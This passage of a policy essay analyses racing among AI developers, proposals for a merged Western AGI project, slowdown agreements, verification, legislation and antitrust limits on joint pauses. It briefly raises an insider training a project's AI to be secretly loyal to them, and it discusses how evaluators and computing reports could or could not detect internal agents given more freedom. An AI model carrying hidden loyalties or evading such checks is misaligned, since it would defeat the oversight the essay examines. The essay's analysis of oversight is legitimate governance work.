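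Aghion and colleagues tested this with data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries. They treated lower average profit margins as a sign of more competition, and measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. In their preferred estimates, it peaked at a margin of about 5 percent, and was 36 percent lower at a margin of 10 percent and 31 percent lower at a margin of 1 percent.

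Competition might have looked weak in some industries because a successful innovator had already beaten its rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition caused by privatisations, merger investigations and the European single market, and found a similar curve. The curve was steeper in industries whose firms were closer together in technology. When they measured innovation by research spending, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant, because far fewer firms reported their spending.

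There is reasonable evidence that close rivals push each other forward and that a leader with discouraged followers is under less pressure. But patents don't measure how carefully a firm releases its products. A leader with time to spare could also use it to raise profits or get further ahead. And AI companies that are behind don't seem very discouraged. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, yet they keep releasing competitive models.

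Companies leading in AI have used their leads to be careful for months at a time, while continuing to expand. Google held back its chatbot until OpenAI released one, and Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months. But Anthropic also removed routine approvals from Claude Code while it was one of the most popular coding agents. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its computing in 2025.

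### Should there be a single Western project?

The most concentrated arrangement under serious discussion is a merger of all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether this would be wise. They tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power.

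They agree that a single project would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams within the project might compete with each other, and government could restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition also has some benefits that a merger would remove. Companies look for faults in their rivals' systems and publish safety research partly to seem more responsible than the others. OpenAI's promise in September 2026 to match Anthropic's outside evaluators is a later example of this competition.

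A single project would have only one set of managers, so its restraint would depend on how careful they were. The five developers in the earlier example would hold back an agent for 12, 10, 9, 8 and 3 months, an average of 8.4. If they merged, they would all wait 12 months under the most careful developer but only 3 under the least careful. Merging under the least careful developer wouldn't change the outcome for a weakest-link good, because that developer already determined it, but it would increase harms that add up across developers.

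People outside the project might not notice its mistakes. Hadshar and Davidson point out that fewer people would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. Someone inside could more easily train the project's AI to be secretly loyal to them. The project would also have little reason to sell its best systems, since no competitor would be selling anything similar. It would probably work more closely with the US government than any one of several companies could. These conditions would make it easier for a small group to seize power, possibly permanently.

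The government could reduce the danger through good design, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A company that faces rivals has to sell good products to survive, while a single project would follow these rules only as long as the people in charge wanted to.

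Merging AI projects into one would also have an uncertain effect on security. Attackers would have fewer security systems to break into, and the single project would have more money to protect them. But some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could be more exposed than several small ones. It would be a more attractive target, and foreign spies might attack it harder and sooner. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to keep AI models from criminals and small groups than from China.

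Part of their case looks weaker after the events of 2026. They considered it quite feasible to regulate the bad effects of racing between Western companies, but President Trump rejected calls for guardrails, and the accord he signed with the companies in September was voluntary. If several companies would race with little regulation, a merger would bring more benefit than they assumed. But their worry about power doesn't depend on regulation being feasible, and a government that resists limits on AI companies might be just as reluctant to limit its own project.

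### Would a freeze protect the leaders?

Capability can also become more concentrated without mergers if a slowdown stops smaller developers from catching up. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports that several smaller companies objected for this reason after the leading companies called for slower progress in September 2026. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, argued that whoever had the strongest model in an industry-wide freeze would dominate the market. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a slowdown agreed in private would lock in the advantage of companies that already had the most computing power, money and customers.

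These companies have an obvious interest in avoiding a freeze. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, made much the same argument, and WKAR mentions no such interest on his part. He said that when powerful companies lock up a market, their smaller rivals can only sell themselves to one of the leaders or close. Four customers also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI that month, alleging that the companies had made an illegal deal to slow AI down and that it would delay improvements to the customers' paid subscriptions.

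Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and argues that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down, and that it wanted the government to require the same testing it already did. Two months after the proposal, Anthropic decided to delay its own next model, which is some evidence against the most cynical reading.

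Applying limits only at the frontier would answer the smaller companies' objection about models fairly well, but it would do less to address their concern about customers. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators, for instance, covers "each frontier AI company". Bellamy's institute could then carry on as before until its models reached the limit, so the rule would help it catch up. But OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and serving users in 2025. If a limit led it to move half of its research computing to its products, it could handle 50 percent more use, and smaller companies would face a tougher competitor.

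A limit at the frontier also gets harder to keep as followers catch up. Suppose five frontier developers stop at an agreed level in January, while five others are six months behind and continue. By July all ten have reached the limit. The original five no longer have a lead, so each has more to lose if somebody goes further, and twice as many developers could do so. If each has a 5 percent chance of defecting in a year, the chance that nobody defects falls from 77 percent to 60 percent.

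The leaders could instead keep moving at half their normal speed, which fits Amodei's statement that pacing doesn't mean halting progress. The followers would then need twelve months to catch up instead of six. That would leave more time for safety research, but the end result would be the same unless the rule also slows the followers when they get close. By then it would no longer protect anyone's technical lead, so it would be fairer than a freeze in January, although the leaders would still have more customers and chips.

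The rule also needs a way to tell who is at the frontier. A limit on computing for the final training run would be fairly easy to state, but a follower that knows what works might reach the same capability with less computing. In an extreme example of such efficiency from Stanford HAI, the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, mainly because its developers chose and cleaned their training data well. A limit on capability would cover such models, but somebody would have to test every follower that might be close. The rule would then lose much of the advantage of having only a few parties to watch.

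### Rivalry between states

Merging every American developer would not end competition with China, but it could give the United States a larger lead. Hadshar and Davidson think this might reduce racing, because a country that is further ahead can slow down later without losing its lead. The five American developers in Epoch AI's table together had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. At its rate of growth, OpenAI would take eleven months to reach that total. The real gain from merging would be smaller, since the merged project would still have customers to serve, and Hadshar and Davidson expect more bureaucracy and less innovation.

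China might also respond by merging its own developers, leaving one project in each country and only two parties that would have to agree. But if their models were still only months apart, they would resemble the two equals in the first table, and each would risk losing military advantage by waiting, whereas a company mostly risks losing customers. Hadshar and Davidson add that a project founded to beat China would find it politically harder to slow down at the critical moment, even with a larger lead.

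China's shortage of chips limits how fast it could respond. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling reduces the shortage somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

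A slowdown by American AI companies might not let China overtake the United States, though many people assume it would, and Trump wrote that China was the only one happy about the idea. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that assumption. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, read about promising methods and reuse ideas that American companies have already paid to test. If American developers held each finished model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might stay the same or grow.

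Limits on computing power would reduce the United States' lead more. ChinaTalk expects it to keep some of that lead, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing as the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its computing power loses less ground than the size of the cut suggests. If computing power grows fourfold a year, giving up half would return a developer to the amount it had six months earlier. That would erase nearly all of the lead over China if all progress depended on computing power. The loss would be smaller if much of the progress came from better methods that need few chips.

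If ChinaTalk is right, American companies can more easily slow down together without waiting for China, at least by delaying releases. Its argument is less reassuring about a merger. A delay gives China no new reason to speed up, whereas Hadshar and Davidson fear that a single American project might provoke China into blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of TSMC chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. A blockade would therefore do China serious harm, but its leaders might accept that if they believed the American project was about to gain a permanent advantage.

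## What could keep the least willing actor inside an agreement?

Developers that stay separate can still change the choice the least willing one faces. In the four-payoff model, an actor gets V if everyone holds back, gets d if it deploys alone, and loses r if it waits while another actor deploys. The other developers can make defection less profitable, make each actor less afraid that the rest will defect, or reduce the number of actors whose restraint matters.

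| Instrument | Gain from defecting | Fear that others will defect | Number of actors who matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise that binds once enough have joined | Removes it until the agreement starts | Makes it safe to sign first | Sets how many must join |
| Payments and help | Lowers it relative to holding back | Little effect | No effect |
| Verification | Lowers it if others respond to a breach | Reduces it | No effect |
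| Law with penalties | Lowers it | Reduces it | Covers only actors within the law's reach |
| Antitrust exemption | No direct effect | Lets rivals make firm promises and check them | No effect |

### Promises that wait for each other

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or halt its work if its competitors "at or near the frontier also did so in a verifiable manner". Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it is unusual for a leading company to say it would halt its most lucrative products on any terms.

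But actors who make promises of this kind can all end up waiting for each other. If two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, they can keep their promises either by both stopping or by both carrying on indefinitely.

OpenAI's charter makes another conditional promise, to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, objects that the charter doesn't define such a project or say what counts as close, so no rival could tell when to rely on the promise.

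A minimum-participation clause solves the waiting problem. Each company signs now, but the agreement binds nobody until a stated number have signed. The table shows one company's payoffs, assuming that the clause requires every company to sign and that they all deploy if the agreement doesn't take effect.

| | All the others sign | At least one other doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| This company signs | V | 0 |
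| This company doesn't sign | 0 | 0 |

A company that signs early no longer risks r, because it can keep deploying until the others join. A company that refuses can't get d, because its refusal frees all the others to deploy. In the earlier example of ten actors, the tenth got 10 if everyone held back and 11 by deploying alone. With this clause, it chooses between 10 and 0, so it signs. Once the agreement starts, it could still gain 1 by cheating, so the others also need a way to detect cheating and respond to it.

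If an agreement can't take effect until every member ratifies it, each member has a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several never have. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by industrialised countries that accounted for 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States refused, the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, months after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

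Requiring fewer signatures weakens each developer's veto but makes it easier to stay out. In the earlier example of five developers who each wrongly refuse with probability 0.16, the chance that the agreement fails to start is 0.58 if all five must sign and 0.18 if four are enough. But under the four-signature rule, a developer that expects the other four to sign can refuse and deploy alone.

The clause could also count computing power instead of companies, much as Kyoto counted emissions. Suppose it required 85 percent of the computing power used by the five American frontier developers. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, the agreement could then start without xAI, but not if any of the other four stayed out. That threshold would make sense if xAI alone were too small to make the others follow it, but less sense if one badly supervised agent could do the damage.

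### Paying the weakest member

Some actors would be worse off under a strict agreement even if everyone kept to it, so a clause about numbers won't persuade them to sign. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, examine whether the others can pay such an actor to join. Player i gets

Bᵢ(Q) − Cᵢ(qᵢ),

where qᵢ is its own effort, Q is the smallest effort anyone makes, B is the benefit and C the cost. Each player has an ideal level, the one it would choose if it could set everybody's effort. Without an agreement, the lowest ideal level decides the outcome. Members of an agreement choose the level that is best for them jointly, and any member can leave.

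An agreement adds nothing if the players are identical, because they already want the same level. If they differ, an agreement can raise the level only by including the player who wants the lowest level, and that player would then do better outside it. Caparrós and Finus prove that no agreement that raises the level is stable without payments between members, but that at least one always is with them. In their scheme, each member receives what it would have earned by leaving, plus a share of any surplus. How the members divide the surplus doesn't affect whether the agreement is stable.

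Suppose three developers have ideal efforts of 9, 8 and 2. Each one's benefit is its ideal effort times Q, and its cost is half the square of its own effort.

| Members of the agreement | Effort everyone makes | Payoffs before any payment | Stable with payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 16, 14 and 2 | – |
| First and third | 5.5 | 34.4, 28.9 and −4.1 | Yes |
| Second and third | 5 | 32.5, 27.5 and −2.5 | Yes |
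| All three | 6.3 | 36.9, 30.6 and −7.4 | No |

The first developer can pay the third 6.1 to cover its loss and still have 28.2, far more than the 16 it gets without an agreement. The second developer raises its effort to 5.5 without any payment, because that is still below its ideal. This unpaid increase is a large advantage over agreements on goods that depend on total effort, where outsiders usually do less when members do more.

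But each of the two more willing developers would rather let the other pay. If the second developer paid, the first would get 32.5 without paying anything. An agreement among all three therefore fails, because it produces only 60.2 in total and would need 63.4 to give each member as much as it could get by leaving.

If the second developer's ideal were also 2, all three would stay in the agreement. Effort would fall back to 2 if any of them left, so the first developer could not rely on anyone else to pay. In this example, payments therefore work more easily when one actor wants restraint much more than the rest.

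The model leaves out the private gain from deploying alone, which is the main difficulty with AI agents. A payment can cover this gain too if it is small. In the earlier example, the tenth actor gains 1 by defecting, while its restraint is worth 10 to each of the other nine. They could each pay it 0.12 per period and keep nearly all the benefit. They would have to keep paying for as long as it held back, and stop if it defected. Other actors would then have a reason to seem reluctant so that they would be paid too. Where new developers can enter easily, each payment might also attract another that wants to be paid to wait.

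A leading developer could also help a weaker one by lending it security engineers or safety tests, which would make restraint cheaper. A government could reward restraint with legal protection. Liccardo, in *AI doesn't need regulator it needs referee*, proposes that the US government's testing centre, CAISI, define the industry's best safety practices. Models that met them would be protected from liability under state law for the category of risk those practices address. A developer that fell below the standard would lose the protection, so breaking the agreement would cost it more. The protection would matter most to companies with enough assets to be worth suing, and very little to an open-weight developer with no property in the United States.

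### What an inspector can see

According to Anthropic, a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. It must also cover several well-funded laboratories in more than one country, each able to check that the others have stopped. Checking makes each actor more confident that the others are holding back, and it gives a defector less time to benefit before the others respond.

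Evaluators embedded in AI companies are the most promising way to check on agents that a company uses internally. With an employee's access, they could read the agents' logs, look up their permissions and ask staff how they use the agents. Amodei notes that the White House accord recommends similar arrangements across the industry. But evaluators can see only what the company's systems record and what its managers let them access. And if each company has different evaluators who can't share what they learn, no company becomes more confident about its rivals.

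Companies could also report how much computing power they use, or their cloud suppliers could report it. A frontier training run occupies a very large number of chips for weeks, so it is hard to hide from the supplier. Total computing use reveals much less about agents, because the same chips can train a model, serve customers or run agents for the company's own researchers.

The next table is a rough judgement of what each method could detect.

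| Breach | Embedded evaluators | Reports of computing power | Buying the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run early | Yes | Probably | No |
| Removing approval steps from an agent on sale | Yes | No | Yes |
| Giving internal agents more freedom | Yes, with access to the logs | No | No |
| Training in a data centre the company hasn't disclosed | Probably not | Only if the supplier reports it | No |

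Reports on computing use are suited to checking an agreement to pause training, but checking an agreement about how freely agents run inside a company depends almost entirely on people with inside access. The least willing actor is also the least likely to give them that access unless a law or a contract requires it.

Someone must also be able to act on what the inspectors find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block a deployment. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, modelled on aircraft testing, would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail.

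### A limit with penalties

A legal penalty deters an actor if the expected cost exceeds its gain from defecting. If q is the chance that the regulator detects a breach and F is the penalty, the condition is

qF ≥ d − V.

A penalty of 2 is enough to deter the tenth actor, which gains 1 by defecting, if the regulator catches half of all breaches. If it catches one in ten, the penalty has to be 10. A law also helps the actors that want to hold back, because they know their competitors face the same penalty.

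In November 2026 Amodei outlined a law that would restrict how companies use new models internally as well as how they sell them. Developers would have to assess risks before they trained a frontier model or used it internally. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) lists mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, carried out by government agencies or organisations they license. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, but only through a defined procedure.

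The proposed speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that an agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If a developer releases a new model every six months, a 60-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most a third and a 90-day wait by at most half, compared with 8 percent for Anthropic's own 14-day wait. Compliance would be hard to check from outside, because the rule concerns what agents do inside the company.

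Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a stricter proposal, a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would need even stronger enforcement, because an actor that broke it successfully would have no lawful competitors.

### The objection that leaders would write the rules

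Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's leading firms gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Critics of Amodei's plan make two complaints of this kind.

One objection is that rules cost small companies more than large ones. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* compares the plan to the US meat inspection law of 1906. The big Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection, partly because it reopened European markets to them, and persuaded Congress to make taxpayers fund it. Smaller competitors then had to meet the same requirements. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, similarly argues that only companies with large legal teams could comply, so the leading companies would shut out everyone else.

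The other is that the leaders would influence the inspectors. Hot Air, a partisan site very hostile to Amodei, claims the organisations likely to do the testing have received money from Anthropic or its associates, or have close personal ties to them. The accusation that he designed the plan for this purpose is speculation. But a regulator could sensibly guard against the risk by choosing and paying the evaluators itself and barring those with a financial interest in any developer. Le Pogam adds that the plan doesn't explain who would control officials with the power to shut down an AI model.

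A size limit would mostly resolve the complaint about cost, but not the problem of biased inspectors. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up like Argil would be exempt.

Limiting the rules to large developers also exempts some of the actors most likely to abandon restraint. The developer of OpenClaw, for example, had far too little revenue to be covered. This gap has little effect on competition, but it matters a great deal if a single agent can cause a disaster. Regulating the large developers whose models small developers use in their scaffolds would partly close the gap, but it wouldn't reach anyone who runs an open-weight model instead.

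### What bound developers in December 2026

No US federal law required a licence for frontier AI or testing before release, or let an official halt a model, as Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* complained in October. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and summarise the risks from internal use for the state. The state can't block a model, and its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is trivial compared with a frontier developer's revenue.

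The November elections made a federal law more likely. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects the Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks a bill could probably get the 60 senators it needs to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by President Trump, who opposes binding rules, it would need 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for it, 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

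Wiblin sees more support in both parties for protecting model weights from theft and tightening controls on chip exports. Those measures could limit how many foreign actors are able to defect, but they wouldn't make any American developer more willing to wait. LawAI, a research institute, describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a broader bill from one Republican and one Democrat. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had long sought a Democratic partner for a bill that would override state AI laws, so the final text might remove some existing limits and add new ones.

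Courts could also impose limits. In November several nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing more advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida and a group of eight other states have asked for orders against OpenAI alone. If only the states succeeded, OpenAI might become the most restrained American developer just because it was the one they sued, while its rivals carried on.

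The European Union's AI Act goes further than US law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, even if the developer publishes the weights. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. These penalties are enough to affect the choices of a developer that sells in Europe, but the Act largely doesn't reach one that stays out of the European market or uses its best model only internally in another country.

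China's main rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover research or internal use, and they don't stop a Chinese developer from publishing model weights for users abroad. None of these laws sets a common limit on how autonomous an agent may be. They bind the least willing actor only if it wants to sell where they apply, and even then they mainly require testing and reporting.

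### May rivals lawfully agree to pause?

Without a law that sets the limit, American developers would have to agree on one among themselves, which may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, regardless of justification. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are normally illegal per se, and that a joint pause looks like one because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

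Safety might not be a sufficient defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers argued in court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous engineering, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

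The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should stop work on similar models. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, there would be no agreement and little legal risk. If each signed a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another's product. A direct agreement between the companies would carry the most risk.

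Felstead points out that the terms that make a pause work also prove that the competitors made an agreement. These terms include firm commitments, duties to notify each other, inspection and penalties for defectors. A minimum-participation clause would add a signed list of the competitors involved. Paying a rival to keep a product off the market would probably look even worse.

Felstead suggests four ways to reduce the uncertainty:

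- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which gives joint research more lenient treatment but excludes agreements to restrict output. The amendment would allow temporary, reviewable restrictions tied to a specific danger.
- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. They have since opened a public inquiry on the subject.
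- Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

Only the first would clearly protect an agreement to pause. The second covers information alone, and the last two wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

Customers have already sued over statements that fell well short of a signed pause. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in California on 18 September 2026, four plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) of agreeing to slow down. They rely mainly on public evidence, especially the other companies' endorsements of Amodei's essay on the day it appeared (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They also allege that company representatives had met regularly since July. They argue in the complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted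 in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for a stream of improvements, so slower improvement at the same price is an overcharge. They concede that the alleged slowdown had not yet affected any product when they sued, which may be a serious weakness. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which consumers claimed that Google's search agreements had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed.

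The suit was still at an early stage in December, with an initial case conference scheduled for the 23rd. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reports that in November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from what appears to be the same case. That ruling didn't decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

The companies disagree about how much legal protection they need. Amodei wrote that the government should at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman saw no need to wait for one. Both could be right, because a company can admit inspectors on its own, but a joint limit on progress requires the kind of agreement that Section 1 covers.

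Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a defined level of danger, a developer that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals, and it wouldn't need a promise from the least willing of them.
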